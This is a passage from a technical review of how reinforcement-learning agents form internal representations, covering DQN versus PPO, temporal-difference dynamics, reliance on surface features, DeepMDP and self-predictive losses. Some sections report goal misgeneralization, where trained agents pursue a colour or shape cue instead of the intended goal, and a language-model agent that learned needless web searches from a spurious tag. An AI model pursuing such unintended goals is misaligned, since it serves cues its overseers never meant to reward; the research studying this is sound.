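The same figures suggest that PPO's activations did not reflect action alone. Among homomorphic pairs, 62 percent share an action, compared with 30 percent of all pairs. If similarity depended only on whether two states share an action, homomorphic pairs would be more similar than average, by a little under half as much as same-action pairs are. But in PPO their similarity was near the average. PPO may also have represented location, which would make homomorphic pairs less similar because the two states lie in different parts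 of the maze.

DQN also learns from stored past play, whereas PPO learns only from data generated by its current policy. To separate this difference from the effect of the loss, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third method, Deep SARSA, which learns Q-values but uses data from its current policy. In a smaller maze with four choices, it grouped homomorphic states as DQN did. This is good evidence that the loss matters more than the source of the data. The control is imperfect because SARSA also received extra rewards based on the distance to the goal, to help it converge, and the paper describes these only for SARSA.

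### Homomorphism or value?

Halvagal and colleagues conclude that DQN learns homomorphisms, but grouping states by value would produce the same measurements. Homomorphic states always have equal optimal values, and the researchers acknowledge that the value function in their maze has the same symmetry as the homomorphism.

With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the Q-values of two mirror-image states ten steps from the goal differ by less than 0.02 for any action, whereas the best Q-values at ten and forty steps differ by 0.24. A network that arranged its activations purely by Q-value would therefore put mirror-image states close together and many same-action states far apart, as the DQN did.

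A better test needs states with equal value that are not homomorphic. A dead end and a junction could both be two steps from the goal. With optimal play each is worth 0.99, and no Q-value differs by more than 0.02. But a wrong turn at the junction takes the agent further away, while a wrong move in the dead end only bumps it into a wall. With weights of 1 and γ, the two states are at least 0.98 apart under the homomorphism metric. If a DQN represented them similarly, its representation would reflect value. Representing them very differently might mean it captures the structure of the task.

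Albers and colleagues came closest to such a test. They compared a consequence metric with Q* in the same network, and Q* fitted better by the end of training. Their metric was bisimulation rather than homomorphism, and their task was tiny. Still, grouping by Q-value explains the main results for DQN in both studies without the extra assumption that homomorphism adds.

Halvagal and colleagues found a weaker contrast between DQN and PPO in two other tasks, using mirror images as a stand-in for homomorphic pairs. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both methods gave high similarity to states with the same action and negative similarity to states with opposite actions, but only DQN made mirrored states more similar than random pairs. In the video game Pong, DQN made mirrored states only slightly more similar. PPO grouped Pong states by action only in its later layers,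 most clearly in the part that outputs the action, where such grouping is almost inevitable. Mirrored states in these games also have equal values, so neither result can distinguish grouping by homomorphism from grouping by value.

The same study gave a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, text descriptions of a small branching maze and recorded its activations for different starting points. States with the same optimal action had similar activations in all six description formats. Homomorphic states had more similar activations than states at the same depth in the maze mainly when the description was a diagram drawn in text characters. The model had received no reward training on this maze, so the result shows which representations a prompt can elicit but provides little evidence about the effect of a reward loss.

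*BiPACE* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, groups situations by the model's late activations. It assumes that situations the policy processes identically have similar late activations, even when they are worded differently. As a control, situations are grouped by overlapping text instead.

### How each loss moves the activations

The two losses help explain why DQN and PPO differ. In a DQN, training on state s and action a pushes the last hidden layer φ(s) along w_a, the output weights for that action, in proportion to the gap between the target and the current estimate. The push stops when the estimate matches its target, so states with equal Q-values end up at the same position along each w_a. In PPO, the policy computes its action probabilities from the scores u_a·φ(s), and raising the probability of action a pushes φ(s) in the direction u_a − Σ_b π(b|s) u_b. Two states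 where the same action works better than expected therefore receive similar pushes, even if one state is worth far more than the other.

Neither push has a component in directions that the output ignores, so neither removes wall colour from them. But states share the encoder's weights, so a training step on one state also changes the representations of others. Differences in the ignored directions could shrink or grow mainly through this indirect effect.

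When PPO's policy and value function share an encoder, both losses train it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that if the value loss dominates, the shared representation may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. In the maze, the policy loss evidently dominated, since PPO's value estimates were less accurate than DQN's.

The effect of each loss is easier to see when the policy and the value function have separate encoders. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. They estimated how much information the activations carry about several quantities. The table shows how each estimate changes when separate encoders replace a shared one.

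| Information about | Policy encoder | Value encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from the present state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are successive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the split with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The policy's representation needs only two points, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The value function's representation needs a point for each possible value, which depends on how many parts remain. An agent can't tell from the value alone whether the current part is defective, so no optimal policy for this task could work from the value function's most compact representation.

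The table shows that the policy encoder gained information about returns even though no value loss acted on it. The researchers traced this gain to the agent's observations, which contained more information about returns because PPO's value function influences which actions the policy learns to take. The fraction of this information that the policy encoder extracted did not change significantly. An agent's representation can therefore appear more value-based because its experience has changed, even if its encoder works as before.

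### What temporal-difference learning adds

DQN uses temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains each value estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Monte Carlo learning instead trains each estimate towards the whole return, once it has been observed. Both methods aim at the same values, but *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) shows that their estimates follow different paths towards those values.

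They treat learning as continuous and give each state its own value estimate. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, the error e in the estimates changes under TD learning as

de/dt = −(I − γP) e

An eigenvector of P is a pattern over states that P scales by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. The part of the error along this eigenvector shrinks as exp(−(1 − γλ)t).

For example, suppose an agent moves between two rooms, changing rooms with probability 0.1 at each step. An error that is equal in both rooms has λ = 1, and an error that is positive in one and equally negative in the other has λ = 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the shared error shrinks at a rate of 0.1 and the difference at 0.28. The estimates for the two rooms therefore become similar well before they are correct, because the agent passes between the rooms. This happens even if neither room gives a reward. Under Monte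 Carlo learning, both errors shrink at the same rate and the estimates gain no extra information about the transitions.

Appearance still affects TD learning under this kind of structure. If the rooms come in red and blue versions and the agent never passes between colours, an error that is positive in red rooms and negative in blue ones also has λ = 1, so it is among the slowest to disappear. If the colour changed at random at every step, the same pattern would have λ = 0 and disappear ten times as fast. The theory therefore predicts that TD learning will treat a constant background differently from a flickering one, although neither is relevant to reward.

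These results concern value estimates, and extending them to a network's activations requires further assumptions. Lyle and Rowland find no general guarantee that features capture the transitions when the network learns its features and output weights together. If rewards are rare, the output weights may shrink almost to zero, and then the features stop changing. Lyle and Rowland do prove that features align with the slowest patterns in the transition matrix P if there is no reward and the network has very many outputs with fixed random weights.

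*Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (2023) also finds no guarantee for ordinary joint training, because rewards can interfere, but it proves one for when the output weights and the features learn on different time scales. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies features that predict many quantities at once. In the case it analyses most fully, features can stop changing at various sets of patterns that the transitions preserve, but only the set with the largest eigenvalues is stable.

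The patterns in these theorems are also the eigenvectors of the successor representation. To the extent that TD learning causes a network to encode them, the network groups states by where the agent goes next, so it represents red and blue corridors differently. A similarity analysis could therefore provide evidence that a DQN reflects transitions but no evidence that it reflects bisimulation.

### Weak generalization between states

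Under the same equation, errors that vary sharply from one state to the next shrink fastest because they have low or negative eigenvalues, so TD learning fits abrupt local differences in value before the broad trend. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that fitting these abrupt differences early teaches a network to treat each state separately.

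To test this, they sampled states, trained the network for one step on a single state, and recorded how much the value estimate changed at every state in the sample. Repeating this for each state gives a matrix, whose rank is its number of independent rows. In a lookup table, training on one state changes only that state's estimate, so the matrix is nonzero only on its diagonal and has the highest possible rank. If every step changed all the estimates in the same proportions, the rank would be 1.

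DQNs trained on Atari games with frequent rewards developed matrices like those of lookup tables, and generalized less between states than untrained networks. The matrices of DQNs trained without reward kept a low rank. In a Procgen agent with separate value and policy networks, the value network, which received only TD updates, had the highest-rank matrix in every game, at least early in training.

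If two states had identical activations in the last hidden layer, any change to the output weights would affect both equally. Matrices like those of lookup tables are therefore evidence against widespread merging of states. They do not rule out that a DQN merges states with equal values, because most states sampled from ordinary play differ in value and would not be expected to merge.

Lyle and colleagues also trained new networks to reproduce the outputs of finished agents, a method called distillation. The new networks were more robust to image noise than the originals and performed better on unfamiliar levels of several Procgen games. The originals and the copies had roughly the same outputs on the training data, so how a network generalizes depends on the order in which it learns its values as well as on the values themselves.

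Halvagal and colleagues predicted that DQN would transfer well to new tasks, although this evidence suggests the opposite. They reasoned that a network that captures reflections might reuse them in another game with the same symmetry. They trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and continued training on one of the other games. Compared with agents trained from scratch, DQN scored higher in five of six pairings and PPO scored lower in five of six. DQN gained most from Space Invaders to Breakout, with an average score of 5.45, compared with 4.15 from scratch. It did clearly worse only from Space Invaders to Pong, where the symmetry runs in another direction and the score halved.

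The two findings are compatible, because Lyle and colleagues measured how updates spread between states of the same game, while Halvagal and colleagues measured whether early training on one game speeds up learning in another. But the transfer result is weaker, because it rests on three random seeds per condition and several of DQN's gains were smaller than the standard deviation. When pretraining lasted 200 million steps, many agents showed neutral or negative transfer.

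DQN and PPO differ in ways other than symmetry that could affect transfer. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) related six general properties of representations to transfer across more than 25,000 agent-task combinations, but did not measure task symmetries. Halvagal and colleagues suggest training PPO with an added loss that makes its representations of homomorphic states similar, which would show whether the symmetry itself improves transfer.

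## When do agents rely on surface features?

In experiments by Albers and colleagues, small DQNs learned to ignore a superfluous number that predicted nothing because it was drawn at random. Surface features are often less random. If an agent trains on a limited set of game levels, each with its own scenery, the scenery identifies the level and so predicts how much reward will follow. The training loss does not penalise a network for using the scenery.

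### A background that identifies the level

Suppose the corridor has a bend that hides the exit at the start. One of the two training levels has red walls and begins three steps from the exit, and the other has blue walls and begins ten steps from it. The opening images differ only in colour.

With γ = 0.9, the starting values are 0.81 and 0.39. A network that ignores colour has to give both the same estimate. The best it can do is the average, 0.60, which leaves a squared error of about 0.045 on each level. Now let the estimate depend on colour:

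V = b + u·c, where c is 1 for red walls and −1 for blue

Setting b = 0.60 and u = 0.21 removes the error entirely, and gradient descent moves the two numbers there from any starting point.

Colour doesn't help the policy, because the best action on both levels is to walk forward. On a new level with blue walls and an exit three steps away, a value estimate based on colour would be 0.39 instead of the correct 0.81, but a policy that ignored colour would work as well as before.

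The red and blue starting states are not bisimilar here because they are at different distances from the exit. An encoder that separates them captures a real difference in consequences, but it relies on a cue that fails on new levels.

### Values need details that policies do not

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents generalize badly when the policy and the value function share an encoder, because predicting value can require information that choosing an action doesn't. Their example is two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game. The opening frames show the same arrangement of objects, against a black background in one level and a blue one in the other. The best action in both is to move right, but a trained PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. Reaching the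 goal gives a reward of 10, so with their discount factor of 0.999 the starting values are about 9.77 and 9.52. To predict both values, the network has to tell the levels apart.

A PPO agent trained on 200 levels evidently relied on surface features. Its value estimate rose almost linearly over the course of a Ninja level, although a single frame does not show how many steps remain. After training on 10,000 levels, the linear trend disappeared and the agent played new levels better. Across agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels, those with higher value loss also had higher test scores. This correlation is only weak evidence that relying on surface features to predict value hurts generalization, because extra levels would make values harder to fit and policies more general even if the value and policy shared no features.

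Changing the architecture gives better evidence. Raileanu and Fergus trained separate networks for the policy and the value function, and made the policy network also predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Advantages vary less between levels than values do. In the corridor with the bend, the advantage of a step back differs by only 0.08 between the red level (−0.15) and the blue one (−0.07), while the values differ by 0.42. On a scale where PPO scores 100, this method scored 162 on new levels and 131 on training levels. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), which trains the policy's encoder to predict values, scored higher on training levels (145) but lower on new ones (152). In most games, scores also fell when the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, or when a single network produced the policy, values and advantages.

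Garcin and colleagues, who found less level information in a separate policy encoder and more in a separate value encoder, support the argument in part. They prove that the average return on training levels exceeds the average over all levels by at most

√( 2D² · I(Z;L) / |L| )

where |L| is the number of training levels, I(Z;L) is the information that the policy's activations carry about which level the agent is in, and no value exceeds D/2 in size. If values cannot exceed 10 and there are 200 levels, activations that identify the level perfectly allow a gap of up to 4.6. The 20 percent cut in level information that they measured lowers the bound by only 11 percent. The bound also runs one way: a policy encoder with little level information must generalize well, but one with a lot need not generalize badly.

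Their results complicate the argument in another way. The separate policy encoder carried less level information but more information about returns, so value information cannot all be level-specific. They split it into two parts:

I(Z;V) = I(Z;V|L) + [ I(Z;L) − I(Z;L|V) ]

The first term is information about value that holds within levels, such as "the door looks large, so the exit is near". The bracketed term is information from recognising the level, such as "the walls are red, so the exit is near". Only the bracketed term should harm generalization. PPG fits this account, because training its policy encoder to predict values helped when each batch covered a large and varied set of experience, and such batches favour rules that hold across levels.

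The two studies disagree about whether predicting advantages helps once the networks are separated. Raileanu and Fergus argued that separation alone would leave the policy without a useful training signal, which predicting advantages supplies. Garcin and colleagues found that separation alone improved PPO on both training and new levels, and that adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference.

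### Cues that duplicate other information

In the corridor with the bend, colour supplied information that the rest of the image lacked. Often a surface feature only duplicates information that is available elsewhere in the image, and then the loss is indifferent between the two. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework around this case. They keep the underlying MDP fixed and change only the observation, which combines two functions of the state s:

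o = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

Here f represents what stays the same on every level, such as the player and the monsters, while g_θ represents what changes with the level θ, such as the scenery. Observational overfitting means relying on g_θ.

A linear version shows why reward cannot prevent it. Let f(s) = W s and g_θ(s) = W_θ s, where the columns of each matrix are perpendicular and of length 1, so that WᵀW and W_θᵀW_θ are both the identity. Suppose the best action is Ps. A policy can apply αPWᵀ to the first part of the observation and (1−α)PW_θᵀ to the second. Its action is then

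αPs + (1−α)Ps = Ps

whatever α is, so every α earns the same reward in training. On a new level θ′ the second term becomes (1−α)PW_θᵀW_θ′s, which is unrelated to the right action, and only α = 1 still works. Training tends to settle on a mixture. In a least-squares version of the problem, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. With one level that means α = ½, and with n levels whose random projections barely overlap it means α ≈ n/(n+1). More levels reduce the reliance on scenery without ending it.

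The motivating case was the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where agents earned reward for moving forward through 47 training levels. Saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel influences the output, highlighted the scoreboard (the timer and score) and the clouds and textures that scroll as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target reward in training. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40.

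Network design also affects which cue an agent uses. In a simple control task, Song and colleagues showed networks only the level-specific part of the observation. The design used in DQN could memorise 30 levels, while a larger design that generalised better in CoinRun could not memorise even two.

Later work found similar cues elsewhere. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopted the framework and stressed that many policies may fit the observed data while few capture the true mechanism. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height predicts the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that agents learned to use the paddle's position and played worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. Saliency maps had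 highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents had seemed to attend to everything relevant. This is a reason to trust the scoreboard experiments in Sonic more than the maps. In tests on 17 Atari games, Blüml and colleagues found that all the deep agents tested, including DQN and PPO, performed worse on altered versions, most of which were designed to be no harder for people.

Language-model agents also learn to rely on surface cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually call for web search, and 500 mathematics problems. They put an irrelevant tag resembling a web index entry before every factual question. When the tag later appeared before school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.9 percent without the tag. Accuracy hardly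 changed (83.0 against 84.4 percent), so a reward for correct answers gave the agent almost no incentive to stop searching. Penalizing the agent for each search that another model judged unnecessary removed the effect.

Robot policies can rely on camera angle, background and lighting in the same way. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that training a policy to predict future representations and suppress visual differences organized its final representation more by task than by appearance.

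### Agents trained on coloured shapes

If two cues predict reward equally well, reward alone cannot determine which one an agent will follow. Brown and Young (2026) studied this choice in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using PPO agents in randomly generated 8×8 mazes. Each agent had to reach a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. If the goal is always a red cross, an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to go to the cross or to the red object.

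The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them on a second goal, which gave 96 more. The first analysis covers these 108 agents. The second adds 190 agents whose training mazes could also contain an unrewarded object, for a total of 298. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first in each of 100 episodes. Adding one new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs.

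Training put no direct constraint on these choices, so the agents might have chosen erratically. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores determined the probability of the agent choosing one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices on the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 percent of those remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore largely consistent, although this test does not explain where the preferences came from.

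Shape usually influenced preferences more than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, though one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

Agents also kept their preferences for the features of earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature. Training on a red cross after a red diamond strengthened the preference for red but produced only a weak preference for crosses.

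### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's latent policy gradient model predicts these preferences from the sequence of training goals. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten variables and simulates how training changes those variables.

1. A list φ of ten numbers describes each object, with one entry for each colour and shape. The entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise.
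2. Ten variables w summarize what the agent has learned. An object's score is v = φ·Sw, where the matrix S sets how fast each feature gains influence and how much training on one feature affects another.
3. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is e^{v_a} / (e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. To simulate training on one goal, the model sets p = e^v / (1 + e^v) and takes 100 steps of gradient ascent on p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). The second term keeps p below 1. A second stage of training starts from the w that the first produced.
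5. Brown and Young chose S, τ and the starting value of w, 57 numbers in all, so that the predicted choices matched the observed ones as closely as possible across all the agents.

The gradient in step 4 is

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

so w moves only along Sᵀφ and stops when the goal's score reaches 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, that score is 1.43, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.81. If an earlier stage has already raised the score of one of the goal's features, less remains to be learned about the other. Psychologists call the same effect in animals blocking: an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that is added later.

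The fitted S gives the following contributions to an object's score, if w starts at zero and each stage of training runs until w stops changing:

| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the diamond keeps nearly all its influence, and the cross gains far less than it does when trained alone.

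The model predicted the preferred object 87.71 percent of the time when reaching neither object was a possible outcome, and 79.03 percent when the predictions covered only the choice between the two objects. The average divergence between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing. A version that used only the last training goal had a divergence of 0.204, so earlier goals matter. The order of the goals matters much less, since a version that ignored it had a divergence of 0.153. Even when fitted only to agents with one goal, the model predicted agents with two goals much better than guessing did.

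All this evidence is behavioural. S describes which features act as if they were similar. Brown and Young did not compare it with distances between activations, and they used only one algorithm and one network design.

### Colour, shape and random seeds

In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem, so they seemed to prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the experiment. The images had been so coarse that lines vanished about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. After this was corrected, most agents still preferred the gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

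They explain the apparent preference for colour over shape as largely a side effect of how each agent had learned to detect colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one, and nothing in training determines which. Against a black background, a red line shows up only in the red grid and a green line only in the green grid. Among agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels, roughly half preferred a red line and half a green line. This preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line.

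Brown and Young's red and blue goals each appear in only one grid, so their agents did not face this choice. Brown and Young also used different shapes and a different network, so the two studies need not conflict, but shape does not always matter more than colour.

The random seed affects what an agent learns to prefer, so a single agent is limited evidence. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than single cases such as the red diamond.

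### Features that predict reward only in training

An agent has a reason to use a surface feature only if it predicts reward in training. The scoreboard in Sonic, the opponent's paddle in Pong and the colour of a goal object all do, but they can stop predicting reward when the environment changes. A background that flickers at random is a distractor, which cannot help a network predict reward on any level.

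Training on the value loss pushes the network to use a surface feature if it adds information to the rest of the observation, as the background does in Ninja. If the feature duplicates another cue, as colour duplicates shape in the maze, the loss favours neither cue, and which one the network uses depends on its design, the random seed and earlier training.

A representation can be organized by both a surface feature and value, as long as the feature predicts value on every level the agent has seen. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out the same ambiguity in goals.

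Researchers can tell whether a cue or what it predicted organizes the activations only by using observations that separate the two, as with the lamp over the corridor's exit. In Pong, for example, they could hold the opponent's paddle still while the ball moves and measure whether the activations change with the ball.

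## How does DeepMDP make a representation predict consequences?

An encoder trained only with a loss on values or actions can keep wall colour, scenery or any other surface feature that doesn't raise the loss. One remedy is to add losses on the representation itself. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) trains an encoder so that its representation of the current observation, together with an action, is enough to predict the reward and the next representation.

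### Two losses

A DeepMDP has three parts, usually all neural networks:

1. The encoder φ turns an observation s into a list of numbers φ(s).
2. The reward model R̄ takes φ(s) and an action a and predicts the reward.
3. The transition model P̄ takes φ(s) and a and predicts the next representation.

Training adjusts all three to make two losses small:

L_R(s,a) = | R(s,a) − R̄(φ(s),a) |

L_P(s,a) = W( φP(s,a), P̄(φ(s),a) )

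Here φP(s,a) is the distribution of the next state's representation after taking action a in state s, and W is the Wasserstein distance, based on the straight-line distance between representations. In their experiments, Gelada and colleagues assume that taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state s′, which reduces the second loss to ‖φ(s′) − P̄(φ(s),a)‖.

In the corridor, an encoder could represent each state by its distance to the exit. The transition model would subtract 1 for a step forward, and the reward model would predict 1 for a forward step from distance 1 and 0 otherwise. Both losses would then be zero without either model having to predict pixels.

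### What small losses guarantee

The guarantees require smooth models. For any two representations z₁ and z₂ and any action, the predicted rewards may differ by at most K_R‖z₁ − z₂‖, and the predicted next representations by at most K_P‖z₁ − z₂‖. K_P must be below 1/γ, so with γ = 0.9 an action may push two representations apart by a factor of at most 1.11. Gelada and colleagues call this assumption relatively strong, though they don't need it when episodes end after a limited time. It implies that values computed inside the model change by at most

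K_V = K_R / (1 − γK_P)

per unit of distance. This holds for the model's optimal policy and for any policy that acts the same way everywhere.

Suppose now that L_R and L_P are upper limits on the two losses over all states and actions. For the policies just mentioned, the true Q and the model's Q̄ satisfy

|Q(s,a) − Q̄(φ(s),a)| ≤ (L_R + γK_V L_P) / (1 − γ)

To see why, let e be the largest error in Q̄. The reward model contributes at most L_R to it. The transition model's prediction of the next representation can be off by up to L_P, which changes the value by at most K_V L_P, and the value at the correct representation may be wrong by up to e. So e ≤ L_R + γ(K_V L_P + e), and solving for e gives the bound.

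If Q̄ is close to Q at two states, and Q̄ can't change quickly between them, then Q can't differ much either:

|Q(s₁,a) − Q(s₂,a)| ≤ K_V ‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ + 2(L_R + γK_V L_P) / (1 − γ)

States with very different values therefore can't have nearly the same representation if the losses are small enough. For example, if K_R = K_P = 1 and γ = 0.9, then K_V = 10. For an agent that always walks forward, the corridor states two and nine steps from the exit differ in value by 0.47. With zero losses, their representations must be at least 0.047 apart. With both losses at 0.001, the last term is 0.2 and the minimum distance falls to 0.027. With both at 0.01, the last term is 2, which is larger than any difference in value within the corridor, so the bound no longer rules out identical representations for the two states.

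These bounds apply to the worst state and action, which nobody can measure in a large task. Gelada and colleagues also prove versions for average losses over the states that a policy visits. The average version of the second bound divides each state's loss term by how often the policy visits that state, so the term for a state that comes up once in a thousand steps is multiplied by a thousand.

### A one-way link to bisimulation

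A similar argument bounds the bisimulation metric d, here with weights c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ:

d(s₁,s₂) ≤ [(1 − γ)K_R / (1 − γK_P)] ‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ + 2[L_R + γL_P K_R / (1 − γK_P)]

With the numbers above, the factor in front of the representation distance is 1. If the losses are zero, two states are at least as far apart in the representation as they are in the bisimulation metric, so two states with the same representation must be bisimilar.

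Both losses can be zero even when the encoder keeps bisimilar states far apart. In the corridor, the encoder could store the wall colour as a second number next to the distance. The colour never changes within an episode, so the transition model only has to copy that number, and the reward model doesn't use it. Both losses therefore stay at zero however far apart the numbers for red and blue are. Gelada and colleagues point out that their results hold even when φ is the identity function, which leaves the observation unchanged.

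So the DeepMDP losses keep the encoder from merging some states, but they don't require it to merge any. Each loss is computed for one state and action at a time, and neither compares a red state with a blue one. If an encoder trained this way does merge them, something else caused it, such as a representation too small to hold the colour as well. The theorem also requires the worst-case losses, and Gelada and colleagues only speculate that a version for average losses exists.

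### DonutWorld and Atari

The first experiment used a toy task called DonutWorld. An agent moves around a ring-shaped track, gets reward for the angle it covers clockwise, and moves fastest in the middle of the track. It sees a 32×32 greyscale image, but two numbers are enough to describe its position, so the researchers gave the encoder two outputs. They trained it for 30,000 steps on states and actions drawn uniformly at random. For comparison, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, here to two numbers, and then reconstructs it.

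They then picked a state and shaded every other state by its distance in the representation. These maps showed that the DeepMDP had recovered the agent's position. The autoencoder's distances were less meaningful, even when it reconstructed the images almost perfectly.

A second version is closer to the coloured corridor. It had four identical tracks side by side, and the agent started on one at random and could not leave it. The DeepMDP represented matching positions on the four tracks almost identically. The losses could reach zero without this, because the track, like the wall colour, never changes within an episode. The small, two-dimensional representation probably helped. It had room for four miniature rings, but they would have needed steeper reward predictions, and training penalised steep models. The evidence is only a few maps, with no count over pairs of states.

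For Atari, Gelada and colleagues added the two losses to C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of only their average. The C51 loss and the two added losses trained the same encoder. They ran C51 with and without the added losses three times on each of 60 games, for 200 million frames per run. With the added losses, C51 scored higher in 44 games, lower in 14 and the same in two. Its score rose from 2,926 to 11,846 in Wizard of Wor but fell from 73,943 to 37,854 in Elevator Action.

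The Atari results are game scores, and the researchers did not measure whether bisimilar states moved closer together. Bisimulation also looks less central to the gain because, in a further test, the transition loss alone did as well as both losses together, although the bisimulation theorem needs both to be small. The reward loss alone made performance on Seaquest drop sharply.

### Why the representation can collapse

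If the encoder gives every observation the same representation c, and the transition model always predicts c, the transition loss is zero. In this case, called collapse, the representation contains no information about the observations.

The reward loss discourages collapse because a constant representation can't predict rewards that differ between states. But the effect is weak when rewards are rare. The corridor has 20 states and two actions, and only two of the 40 state-action pairs give a reward, so a constant representation with a predicted reward of 0 has an average reward loss of 0.05.

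In DonutWorld, where almost every move changes the reward, training first pushed the representations towards zero but later moved them away from it. In Atari, when Gelada and colleagues trained the encoder on the DeepMDP losses alone, with C51 learning on top of it, the representation of every state ended up at zero. Larger batches, which contain more varied rewards, did not solve the problem. Adding a loss for reconstructing the image did, but the agent then only matched one whose encoder had random, untrained weights. In the successful Atari agents, the C51 loss also trained the encoder, and since most states differ in value, giving them all the same representation would have increased that loss.

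Most later methods also change how they compute the update. The encoder appears twice in the transition loss, once in the prediction and once in the target φ(s′), so ordinary training can lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. A stopped gradient prevents this by treating the target as a fixed list of numbers. A slow target network takes the target from a second encoder whose weights trail behind those of the first:

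φ̄ ← τφ̄ + (1 − τ)φ, with τ between 0 and 1

A constant still has zero loss under either method, so it isn't obvious why training doesn't end there. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, explained this for a simple case. Their encoder is a matrix Φ with one row per state and one column per feature, and their transition model is linear and always optimal for the current Φ. With a stopped gradient and very small steps, ΦᵀΦ never changes. This is because the update to Φ is built from the model's errors, and the errors of an optimal linear model are uncorrelated with the features it uses. The update is therefore always perpendicular to the existing columns. It rotates them without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so two features that start out different can't become the same.

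Both conditions matter. On 100 randomly generated tasks, the features became more similar to each other when Tang and colleagues let the gradient flow through the target or added noise to the transition model.

The protection is only partial for neural networks, which are not linear. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to transition models that take actions as input and to slow targets, but still only for linear encoders. They then trained neural networks with 50-number representations on simulated robots and measured the representations' rank (how many independent directions they use). Without a stopped gradient, the rank fell far below 50 and the agents earned less reward. Stopped gradients and slow targets both reduced the problem. On 20 small grid-world tasks with rare rewards, only the slow target preserved the rank.

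A high rank doesn't make a representation useful, of course, since a random encoder has one too.

### One framework for self-predictive methods

Ni and colleagues describe many agents by what their encoder's representation would be enough to predict if training fully succeeded. The first condition is that it predicts optimal Q-values, as in DQN. The second, which is the DeepMDP condition, is that it predicts the reward and the next representation. The third is that it predicts the reward and the next observation. The second condition implies the first. The third implies the second, assuming, as they do, that the encoder can compute each new representation from the old one, the action and the new observation.

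The table shows where some agents fit. SPR and EfficientZero are later Atari agents, and OFENet is a method for controlling simulated robots.

| Method | What the encoder learns to predict | Target for the next representation |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | values | none |
| DeepMDP | values, rewards, next representation | same encoder, no stopped gradient |
| SPR | values, next representation | slow copy |
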